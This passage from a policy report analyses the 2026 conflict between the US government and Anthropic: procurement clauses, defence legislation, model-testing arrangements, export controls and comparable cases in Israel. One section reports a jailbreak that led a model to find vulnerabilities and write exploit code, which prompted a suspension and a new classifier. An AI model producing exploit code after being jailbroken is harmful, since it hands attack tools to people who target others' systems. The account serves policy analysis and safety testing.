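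A standard clause would save agencies from bargaining separately over every usage policy. The democratic argument for it also applies to civilian agencies, since Congress decides what the Department of Agriculture may do, just as it does for the Army. The argument from urgency is weaker for civilian agencies. Few of their offices would need an answer in seconds, so a supplier would usually have time to fix an unwanted refusal.

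The clause, which is still a draft and not binding, could also keep Claude out of civilian agencies. If GSA adopted it and Anthropic would not sign, Anthropic could lose much of its civilian business without any official having to call the company a risk. Because the clause would apply to every supplier, it would not involve the retaliation that led Judge Lin to block the President's order.

### Congress and the 2027 defence bill

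Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets Pentagon policy, every year since 1961. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the 2027 bill on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The Senate's committee finished its own on 10 June.

A subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a framework for deploying AI models rapidly and an update of the policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems. The Senate committee went into much more detail. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a set of requirements that would turn the existing review process for autonomous weapons into law and spell out what human judgment involves:

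- operators can supervise the system, intervene and shut it down
- a fail-safe lets them take manual control
- the system gives them enough data to monitor it
- it keeps records of how it selected targets
- it complies with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy

The committee would also create a central record of failures and near misses and prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The prohibition would be similar to a limit in the 2024 framework, but a new president could not undo it with a memorandum.

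The committee accepts fully autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so its position differs from Anthropic's red line. But its conditions could rule out some designs. A drone whose radio link is jammed cannot receive an order to stop, so its makers would have to show that some other fail-safe was good enough. The records of target selection would also help investigators after a disaster. If similar records existed for targeting software such as Maven, investigators could establish whether Claude had contributed to the strike on the school in Minab.

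Carrying out the testing may be harder than passing the legislation. The committee assigns the testing to the Pentagon's independent test office, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The Senate text is weaker on surveillance. It largely follows a bill from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into its draft. The Arms Control Association found the bill less specific about domestic surveillance than competing proposals from other Democratic senators. Republicans may have accepted it partly for that reason, since it mostly builds on policies the Pentagon already follows.

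The Senate Armed Services Committee also dealt with suppliers' control over ordinary equipment. Its summary lists a provision letting troops repair their own equipment in urgent conditions and a rule requiring contractors to justify any restrictions on technical data. Both address a much older complaint than the one about Claude, that the military buys a machine and then finds it needs the manufacturer's permission to fix it. Technical data normally means material such as drawings and manuals, so the rule would probably not give the Pentagon a model's weights.

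In July, Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill because they objected to the administration's handling of the Iran war (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*). The full House had passed its version by mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared it with the Senate committee's version in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The same month, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include robust safeguards in the final law so that the Pentagon would protect safety and ethics and meet its legal obligations.

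On 8 December the House Armed Services Committee released a 4,110-page bill that it called the final text. Smith (2026) reports in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that the committee released the bill separately from a stopgap funding measure, while the Senate wanted to combine the two and add other legislation. Cole (2026) reported the next day in *Competing defense bills emerge* that the two chambers had failed to agree on a compromise and had introduced different versions. The House version, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require unmanned ships to operate autonomously and set standards for autonomous weapons that defend against small drones. Both provisions would give the Pentagon more of the weapons that Directive 3000.09 regulates.

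Committee approval is a poor guide to what becomes law. Republicans in both chambers had voted to rename the Pentagon the Department of War, a priority for Trump and Hegseth, but Cole reports that neither December version includes the change. The Senate's rules on autonomous weapons could be dropped just as easily, and they lack the president's support.

### How easily a later government could undo them

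| Instrument | Who can undo it | Effect on contracts already signed |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's January memo | The defense secretary, with another memo | The "any lawful use" clause stays until both sides amend it |
| NSPM-11 | The president, at any time | Clauses that agencies wrote to comply with it stay |
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon's leadership | Contracts that refer to "Department policy" probably follow the new version |
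| GSA's clause, if adopted | GSA | Agreements keep it until GSA changes them |
| A section of the defence bill, if enacted | Congress, normally with the president's signature | The Pentagon must obey the statute whatever its contracts allow |

A rule's formal strength does not predict very well how long it will last. NSM-25 came from a president and lasted less than 20 months. Directive 3000.09 came from a lower level of government, but its central phrase has lasted from 2012 through three changes of president, possibly because the directive prohibits no weapon outright, so a new administration can do most of what it wants without repealing anything. NSM-25 contained actual prohibitions and was closely associated with a president whom his successor wanted to repudiate. Two examples are too few to show which of these differences mattered more, but a developer hoping for a strict and lasting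 limit on the Pentagon would be unwise to rely on either kind of document.

Statutes are harder to repeal than agency directives, and they can add safeguards to them. The 2026 defense act requires the Pentagon to report any waiver of Directive 3000.09 to Congress and explain it, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. But a defense secretary can still rewrite the directive so that fewer weapons need a waiver, which would reduce what the Pentagon has to report.

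Contracts can preserve a policy after its repeal. A future secretary could quickly revoke the January memo, but the "any lawful use" clause would remain in companies' agreements. The Pentagon would have little reason to give up rights it already held, so a developer would probably have to offer something in return to remove the clause.

### How far the dispute caused the new rules

The private argument with Anthropic began before the January memo that set the "any lawful use" policy, and Hegseth may well have had the company in mind when he wrote it. If so, the private disagreement helped cause the policy, which then led to the public break. GSA borrowed its language from that policy, so the language is weak evidence that the public fight changed anything.

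The preference for several suppliers also appeared earlier, in the Pentagon's 2025 awards to four developers and the January memo's call for replaceable parts. The dispute probably made the work more urgent, because officials suddenly had to replace a model they were using in a war.

The no-disable requirement has a stronger connection to the dispute. It closely follows the government's arguments in court and came two days after Hegseth refused to reconsider Anthropic's exclusion. The idea was not new, since Israel had already written terms against cutting off service into a cloud contract with Google and Amazon. But the US government had accepted ordinary software licences for years without a presidential order on the subject. The rule on terminating contracts for a "pattern of conduct" has an even stronger connection, because Anthropic was the only frontier developer the government had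 publicly accused of anything like such a pattern.

The new rules on autonomous weapons would probably have come anyway. The Pentagon wants many more of these weapons, and in 2023 members of both parties in Congress had proposed the ban on AI nuclear launches. The dispute may have affected the timing, because the Arms Control Association counted several bills on military AI introduced within a few weeks of the committee's vote. The dispute had less effect on purchased data. Amodei had asked Congress in February to close that gap, but the senators who wanted more specific protections did not get them into the committee's text.

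## Cooperation on cyber security and model testing during the dispute

The dispute over contract terms did not end cooperation on cyber security. While the Pentagon spent the spring and summer of 2026 removing Claude from its systems, other US agencies tested Anthropic's newest models and worked with the company on policy. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly started using one of those models. However, the cooperation led to a separate, serious conflict in June.

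### How the testing agreements work

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a voluntary agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, the federal standards agency. The agreements let the institute test major new models before and after release. In 2025, the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) but kept the testing.

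CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the tests focus on cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Developers often give CAISI a version with reduced safeguards or none, because testers learn little about what a model can do if it only refuses their requests. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

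If a test goes badly, the developer decides what to do. The agreements provide for sharing information and for "voluntary product improvements", but CAISI cannot block a release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also did not make test results public.

Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, shows why both sides wanted such arrangements. Much of the information needed to recognize a dangerous question about nuclear technology is secret, so Anthropic could not have built a good classifier alone. In 2025 the two announced a classifier they had built together to separate worrying questions from ordinary ones, such as a student's question about reactors. The dispute with the Pentagon forced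 the agency's teams to pause projects that used Claude, but a classifier on Anthropic's own service can keep working even if no government employee uses the model.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding software vulnerabilities to release to the public. It instead gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix vulnerabilities before attackers used them, and in June it extended access to about 150 more organisations. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers also used the model to find a mathematical attack that weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, although the attack affected no system in use.

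Two sources told Axios that the NSA was using Mythos Preview by 19 April. Axios also reported that the military was broadening its use of Anthropic's tools. At the time, Pentagon lawyers were arguing in court that those tools threatened national security. Reuters could not immediately verify the Axios story (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). By June, the *Financial Times* was reporting that the NSA used Mythos to carry out cyberattacks, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75*.

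If these reports are right, at least one Pentagon agency needed the model badly enough to use it despite the supply chain risk designation. The Pentagon's 180-day phase-out could explain why an agency kept using an older Claude model for a while, but it would not explain the use of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced a month after the designation. The Pentagon could argue that an analyst searching for flaws depends much less on a supplier's goodwill than a commander in combat does, since a refusal from Mythos might delay the analyst by only an afternoon. That distinction is sensible, but the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed from all of its systems.

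Civilian agencies had more freedom to work with Anthropic. In March Judge Lin had blocked the President's order to stop using Claude, which made cooperation legally easier, though the administration still had to choose it. About three weeks after the ruling, Amodei and the administration held their first talks about working together since the dispute began. Over the following weeks, Anthropic worked with the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the National Cyber Director's office on policy for models like Mythos.

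### The June executive order

That policy became an executive order, which President Trump signed on 2 June, the day before Hegseth refused to reconsider Anthropic's exclusion. Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) sets out a process for models with advanced cyber capabilities:

1. The NSA and other agencies develop classified tests, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
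2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that description.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The order states that this process does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models, and it doesn't specify what happens if the government finds something alarming during the 30 days.

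CAISI has a minor role in this process. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work, while CAISI's parent body, NIST, advises through the Commerce Department. Days after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about the pause. The secrecy is partly justified, because a public ranking of models by hacking ability would help criminals choose one. But it prevents outsiders from checking whether the government judges every developer by the same standard.

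The administration finished the details of the voluntary framework in August. It had still not published them in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Fortune (2026) reported that developers would have to keep a model in a high-security environment during the review, log all access and limit their employees' use of it. The limit on employees' use could disrupt work at a company whose engineers rely on unreleased models every day.

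### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A week after the order, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June, the government sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give foreign nationals access to either model, including those in the United States and on its own staff. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

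The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a prompting method that bypasses a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them too. It also said that recalling a model over such a narrow jailbreak would set a standard that would halt new releases by every frontier developer.

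Commerce had some reason for alarm. As the Center for AI Safety pointed out, Anthropic had decided that the model was too dangerous to release widely without safeguards, so a way around them could be dangerous too. An official who read Amazon's report that Friday may not have been able to tell whether the trick was narrow or the first sign of a more general one. By Anthropic's account, however, the letter did not explain the concern and the government at first gave only verbal evidence, so the company had to work out for itself what to fix.

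Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the legal basis for the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. It was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China. The letter to Anthropic cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

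Commerce also had to treat using Fable as exporting it. Under the export rules, releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. But someone who asks Fable a question receives an answer, not the model's weights or code, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department's best argument is that a rival could send Fable huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. *Harvard Law Review* argues that this would stretch the rules, because giving a compiled program to a foreigner inside the United States doesn't count as an export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

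The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never rule on whether the directive was lawful. Similarly, *Bernstein* produced no lasting ruling because the government relaxed its export rules in 2000.

Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, returned before Fable. On 26 June Commerce let selected American companies and government agencies use it, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. The companies included organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, MeriTalk reported. Fable returned on 1 July, after a 19-day absence.

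In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted more harmless coding work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's specialists thought highly of the safeguards that were in place when Commerce ordered the suspension. Anthropic had also worked with the government to test those safeguards before the launch, but this evidently didn't protect it from the suspension.

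Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, began drafting a common scale for judging jailbreaks. It would measure how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, and how easily people could discover it and turn it into an attack. If Anthropic is right that even its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the same demonstration, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. The scale might have shortened the argument in June, but it doesn't settle whether the company or the government has the final say on a score.

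### The cryptographic weaknesses

In December Anthropic and OpenAI cooperated with the government on discoveries that could have done far more damage than the Fable jailbreak. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not disclose the affected algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027.

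The government's first warnings were confusing. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", while the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office reported no immediate and widespread threat in a separate statement that day. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The price of bitcoin fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the coordinated statements of 5 December as an attempt to calm people. In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, though they supported the government's call for a faster move to the new standards. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took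 this to mean that no cryptographic disaster was imminent.

Withholding the methods gives banks and governments time to change their systems before attackers learn what to look for. It also leaves the NSA with knowledge of weaknesses that most of the world lacks, which it could use to read foreign communications for as long as its targets keep using the old algorithms. There is no public evidence that it has done so, and its call for a rapid switch works against its own interest in interception. But outsiders can't tell how long the NSA knew before it warned anyone, because the companies have not published their discovery dates.

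Under the voluntary review scheme of 1981, researchers sent their papers to the NSA and could ignore its objections. In 2026 two companies consulted officials and then withheld their methods, though no law seems to have required them to. The companies had good reasons of their own to withhold them, since they use the same cryptography as everyone else.

### Why the cooperation survived

One explanation is that the government needed something only Anthropic could provide. This fits the NSA's reported use of Mythos Preview and Commerce's decision to restore Mythos 5 to agencies and infrastructure companies before the public got Fable back. If so, the cooperation could fade once rivals offered equally good models, as happened with Claude in the Pentagon's Maven system.

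An agency's need for a company's technology does not guarantee good relations between them. The Pentagon broke with Anthropic in February even though it had no substitute for Claude on its classified networks, and that dependence may have made it less willing to accept the company's conditions.

The other explanation is that cooperation on testing and cyber defence works because both sides want the same thing and have no dispute over how the government will use the model. CAISI tests several companies' models, whether or not the government plans to buy them, so this cooperation does not depend on one supplier being ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI took opposite positions on the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause, yet they made the December announcement together.

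The NSA's reported cyberattacks seem to contradict this explanation, since attacking foreign networks is not a shared defensive purpose. Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work already allowed offensive cyber operations, and neither of its red lines covered them. Cooperation may therefore depend more on the absence of a disputed use than on a common goal. If the NSA wanted to use Mythos to search purchased records of Americans' movements, the two parties would probably repeat their February dispute.

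The Fable suspension shows how much a shared purpose can help the two sides settle a dispute. Both wanted to keep dangerous hacking abilities away from criminals, but they disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was and who should decide. They settled the matter in less than three weeks, partly because Anthropic could train a classifier to address the problem. A technical fix could not resolve a disagreement about whether a company may refuse a lawful use.

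The Pentagon's dispute did little visible damage to the rest of the relationship. It is harder to say whether it influenced the June suspension. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but cites the "bad blood" between the two sides as a reason to distrust the administration. But the government also asked OpenAI to limit a release that month, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic quickly, whereas a department that wanted to punish the company could have kept them in place for much longer.

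### Whether testing is still voluntary

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6. Instead, it showed the government its plans and, "at their request", released the model on 26 June to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. Altman called this bad news. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had told OpenAI it could launch the model broadly. No statute or published rule had required the company to wait, but the government had just shut off a competitor's newest models over a weekend.

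The Center for American Progress considers this a de facto licensing system. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) is more cautious, describing the June order as voluntary in form but with mandatory implications. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". That wording is hard to reconcile with the order's promise not to require licences.

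Defenders of the arrangement can point out that both companies released their models within weeks, whereas a formal licence might have taken months. An informal process can also adapt quickly as models improve. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. After the suspension, it promised the government expanded early access to its models and safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic said these commitments built on nearly two years of work, so the suspension may only have sped up some of them.

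In September the White House obtained a broader promise from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which signed a one-page accord calling for internal controls, outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord mentions possible future laws or regulations, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. In December the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, reminded the companies of what they had "committed" to in the accord.

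The testing body has also moved closer to the White House. Another Trump order replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in CAISI's name, and the body's officials have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This could make it easier for a political quarrel to affect testing, because the officials who judge a model's safety would answer, at least informally, to the White House during its dispute with the model's developer.

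British officials have much less power over these companies than American officials do. The UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, and in July it worked with CAISI on an evaluation of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. But *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) says that in September the two companies were reportedly planning to keep new models from the institute. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The companies may have had reasons unrelated to Britain's weaker leverage, but they evidently felt able to refuse the institute at a time when refusing the US government could have prevented a launch.

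## Israel and Europe: other ways of settling who controls use

Some of Anthropic's troubles depended on circumstances specific to Washington in 2026, such as section 4713 and a president willing to ban one company's product across the government. Israel and European countries also buy AI and cloud services from private companies, but under different laws and often from foreign suppliers. In 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit. Google and Amazon have a contract with Israel that reportedly forbids them to do the same. France has chosen a French developer for its armed forces.

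### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is an Israeli military intelligence unit that does roughly what the NSA does. On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian*, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that it kept recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the reporters interviewed 11 Microsoft and Israeli sources and saw internal Microsoft documents. In their account, as summarised in Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?*, the unit's commander settled the arrangement with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at a meeting in 2021. The reporters also wrote that most of the recordings were on servers in the Netherlands and Ireland, and that the military used the recordings to help prepare airstrikes in Gaza and the West Bank.

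Microsoft had already investigated Israel's use of its technology once. In May, after complaints from employees and the public, it said it had interviewed dozens of staff and found no sign that the defence ministry had broken its terms. Microsoft (2025) admitted that it could not see what customers did with software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. After the August article, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to carry out a second investigation.

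On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services the unit had been using. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, and that its standard terms prohibit such use. He said Microsoft had applied this principle in every country for more than two decades. Microsoft continued the rest of its work for Israel, including cyber security.

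Microsoft's principle covers more people than Anthropic's red line on surveillance, which protected only Americans and so might not have stopped a similar project aimed at foreigners.

Israeli officials had some grounds for complaint. When Microsoft summarised its terms in May, it mentioned harm to people and unlawful effects on them, but not surveillance. An intelligence agency that considered its work lawful could have read that summary without realising it might lose the service. But Microsoft says it gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. Anthropic had no such chance before Hegseth excluded it.

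### How Microsoft could know

Microsoft promises customers that it will not look at their content, and it says that neither its staff nor Covington did so in this case. They instead examined Microsoft's business records, including financial statements, emails and internal messages. These showed how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services. Such records can show that a customer has stored a lot of data in an unexpected place, but not whose phone calls the data contains.

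Microsoft therefore relied on outsiders for the most important information. Smith thanked the *Guardian* because some of its sources knew things Microsoft could not find out without breaking its privacy promise. The first review had found nothing wrong, so the arrangement would probably have continued without the article.

Relying on leaks is a weak way to enforce a usage policy, because the supplier will miss violations that nobody leaks and could also cut off a legitimate operation over a mistaken news story. Microsoft could switch off its services without seeing what they were used for, whereas Anthropic could neither see how Claude was used on the Pentagon's networks nor switch it off. Microsoft's position is more worrying for a government.

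Covington finished its work without changing its findings. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, describes improvements to how the company reviews national security work before signing a contract, and a new channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. Microsoft is also re-examining how it handles security clearances outside the United States. That could matter as much as the channel, because an employee with an Israeli clearance may know what a project is for but be unable to tell head office. The Decoder complains that the report does not mention the staff who left Microsoft Israel. The head of that office, Alon Haimovich, left in May amid claims that local managers had not been fully open about the ministry's use of Azure, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*.

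### What the unit did next

Unit 8200 had a replacement in mind before Microsoft acted. JNS, citing the *Guardian*, says the unit moved its data out of the Netherlands soon after the August article, reportedly to Amazon's cloud. An Israeli security official said preparations had taken weeks, and other reports mentioned extra backups. If these accounts are right, Microsoft ended its own involvement but probably did little to stop the surveillance.

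The move was less complete than it sounded. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* describes the American prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza accused of taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023. Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, had given the FBI six recordings of calls made that day on his phone lines. In a document that came to light in October 2026, a Shin Bet representative said Israel had been unable to access the originals since Microsoft blocked access in September 2025. The FBI still has its copies, and no judge is known to have excluded them. But Microsoft's restriction, which was meant to protect civilians from surveillance, may have had an effect the company could hardly have foreseen from its storage invoices, by making it harder to prosecute someone accused of killing civilians.

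*Globes* expected the defence ministry to renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026. It reported that military computing units had moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple products such as desktop software. Israel could punish Microsoft by buying less, but it still needed Windows and Office.

The cutoff passes the survival test so far, since the services appear to have stayed off for more than a year. It also does well on the counterfactual test, because the dispute changed what Microsoft did. Amazon and Google show no sign of having copied it, and their own contract with Israel may have prevented them from doing so.

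### Project Nimbus

That contract is Project Nimbus, which provides cloud services to Israel's ministries, public bodies and military. The Government of Israel dates the project to early 2019. Google and Amazon won the main contract in April 2021, beating Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, and agreed to set up data centres in Israel, according to Reuters' *Israel picks Amazon's AWS, Google for flagship cloud project* (2021). The contract is worth about $1.2 billion and runs for an initial seven years.

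Most of what outsiders know about the contract's terms comes from leaks. +972 Magazine, Local Call and the *Guardian* obtained Israeli finance ministry documents, including a final version of the contract, for an investigation that The Wire republished. According to the documents, Israel may use any service as it likes, as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. Google and Amazon may not restrict that use even if it breaches their terms of service. A company that cut Israel off would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties.

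Some of this was public from the start. In 2021 a finance ministry lawyer, Zviel Ganz, told reporters that the companies could not shut down their services, and Communications Today reported that they also could not deny service to particular government bodies. A unit like 8200 would be one such body.

Israeli officials feared that a foreign court might order the companies to stop serving Israel, perhaps because activists had sued them under European human rights laws. They also feared that employees or shareholders might press a company to leave. One document describes the risk that the companies "decide that a certain customer is causing them damage" and stop selling to it. Whatever one thinks of Israel's conduct in Gaza, a country that moves the records of its ministries and army onto foreign companies' machines has good reason to worry about this. Israel's dependence also grew during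 the war. The Associated Press found that the military's use of commercial AI products had risen nearly 200-fold after the October 2023 attack, as Fortune reported.

Google's departure from Project Maven may have contributed to these fears, since Israel began planning Nimbus only months after Google announced that it would leave. This is only a guess, because the published accounts of the Israeli papers mention pressure from employees but not Maven. Google's local cloud chief, Boaz Maoz, gave Israel the reassurance that the Pentagon had lacked in 2018, saying Google would fulfil the contract "even if there are Google employees that oppose working with Israel" (Orbach, 2021, *Only the State of Israel will decide what is done*).

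The leaked contract also reportedly covers cases where a court orders the companies to hand over Israel's data and forbids them to disclose the order. The companies must warn Israel anyway, by paying it a sum based on the telephone code of the country that received the data. A payment of 1,000 shekels would indicate the United States (+1), and 3,900 shekels would indicate Italy (+39). Google called the suggestion that it would evade its legal obligations "categorically wrong". Amazon said it had no process for getting around confidentiality orders, and Israel's finance ministry rejected the claim that Israel makes companies break the law.

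### What Google knew and what it says

Google understood the risks of Project Nimbus before it bid. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes an internal assessment that the company would have "very limited visibility" into Israel's use of its cloud. A consultancy Google had hired advised it to withhold AI tools from the Israeli military. Google went ahead, expecting a cloud region built for Israel to bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, partly from private companies. At the time, its AI Principles still excluded surveillance that broke international norms.

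Google has repeatedly said publicly that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern Nimbus. But according to The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024), an Israeli overview of the contract states that "Adjusted Terms of Service" are "the only terms that shall apply". The finance ministry says the adjusted terms are confidential. When reporters asked about them, Google replied that it had been "very clear" and that nothing had changed.

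Google's statement may be partly true. A second internal report, written after Google won the contract, indicates that Israel agreed to follow the acceptable use policy. But the report describes the policy as a ban on things like computer viruses and illegal images, and says that any conflict with the government's requirements would be settled in the government's favour. On that reading, the policy would do little to stop an Israeli ministry from storing intercepted calls.

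Google also says that Nimbus is not aimed at sensitive or classified military work. Its own documents describe unclassified work for the defence ministry and Shin Bet, with classified work under a separate contract. That makes the claim more defensible than critics suggest, although an unclassified database of phone calls can still be useful for choosing targets. Amazon says only that it respects customers' privacy and cannot see their workloads.

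### How Nimbus compares with the American rules

Nimbus combines two things that the American government later demanded separately, an "any lawful use" clause and the no-disable requirement.

| | Project Nimbus, as reported | American rules of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government may do | Anything Israeli law allows, apart from infringing copyright or reselling the service | Anything American law allows, under an "any lawful use" clause |
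| What the supplier may not do | Restrict or withdraw a service, even if the customer breaches the supplier's terms | Block, disable or degrade a fielded AI system, or materially change it without approval |
| Form | One contract | Clauses that agencies must obtain from every supplier |
| Consequence of a breach | A lawsuit and financial penalties | Possible loss of contracts, and exclusion in an extreme case |
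| When the government wrote it | Before it had a dispute with either supplier | During and after the dispute with Anthropic |

The resemblance is close, but there is no known evidence that the people who drafted NSPM-11 borrowed from Nimbus. They could have read about its terms, since newspapers had described them in detail the previous October. They could also have reached the same idea independently, because any government that depends on a system it doesn't run will eventually ask what happens if the supplier turns it off.

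Israel wrote a rule similar to the American no-disable requirement five years earlier, before it had any comparable dispute with Google or Amazon. If the two governments arrived at the idea separately, the dispute with Anthropic did less to cause the American requirement than the timing suggests. The American government might have added the requirement at its next large purchase anyway, and the dispute would then explain only why it acted in June 2026.

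The American rule also covers changes to a system, which matters more for a language model than for cloud storage. A storage service that stays online still returns the same files after an update, but an updated model may refuse requests it used to answer.

### Europe: a refusal that rests on contract

The European Union has a much broader AI law than the United States, but it would not help a developer that refused military work, because the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European developer that objected to a military use would therefore have "only its contract to stand on" (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*).

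Suppose a defence ministry in Europe asked a local developer for a model that selects targets, and the developer refused because its usage policy forbids that use. No AI regulator could rule that the developer was right, or order the ministry to assess the risks first. If they had already signed a contract, a court could interpret it. Otherwise the ministry would look for another supplier.

There is a reasonable case for leaving defence out of the Act, because European governments decide for themselves how to defend their countries and few would want a civilian regulator to inspect their weapons software. As a result, developers in Europe start from much the same position as those in the United States, where Anthropic also had only a contract to support its two limits.

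Governments differ in what they can do after a developer refuses. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that a European developer would have "no designation to challenge" and no regulator to appeal to. That probably makes a refusal less dangerous for the company, but European governments are not powerless. Britain, which is outside the EU, has used secret notices to demand access to Apple customers' data. EU member states also have their own procurement and security laws, though no European defence ministry is publicly known to have had a dispute with a frontier developer that would test them.

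### France and Mistral

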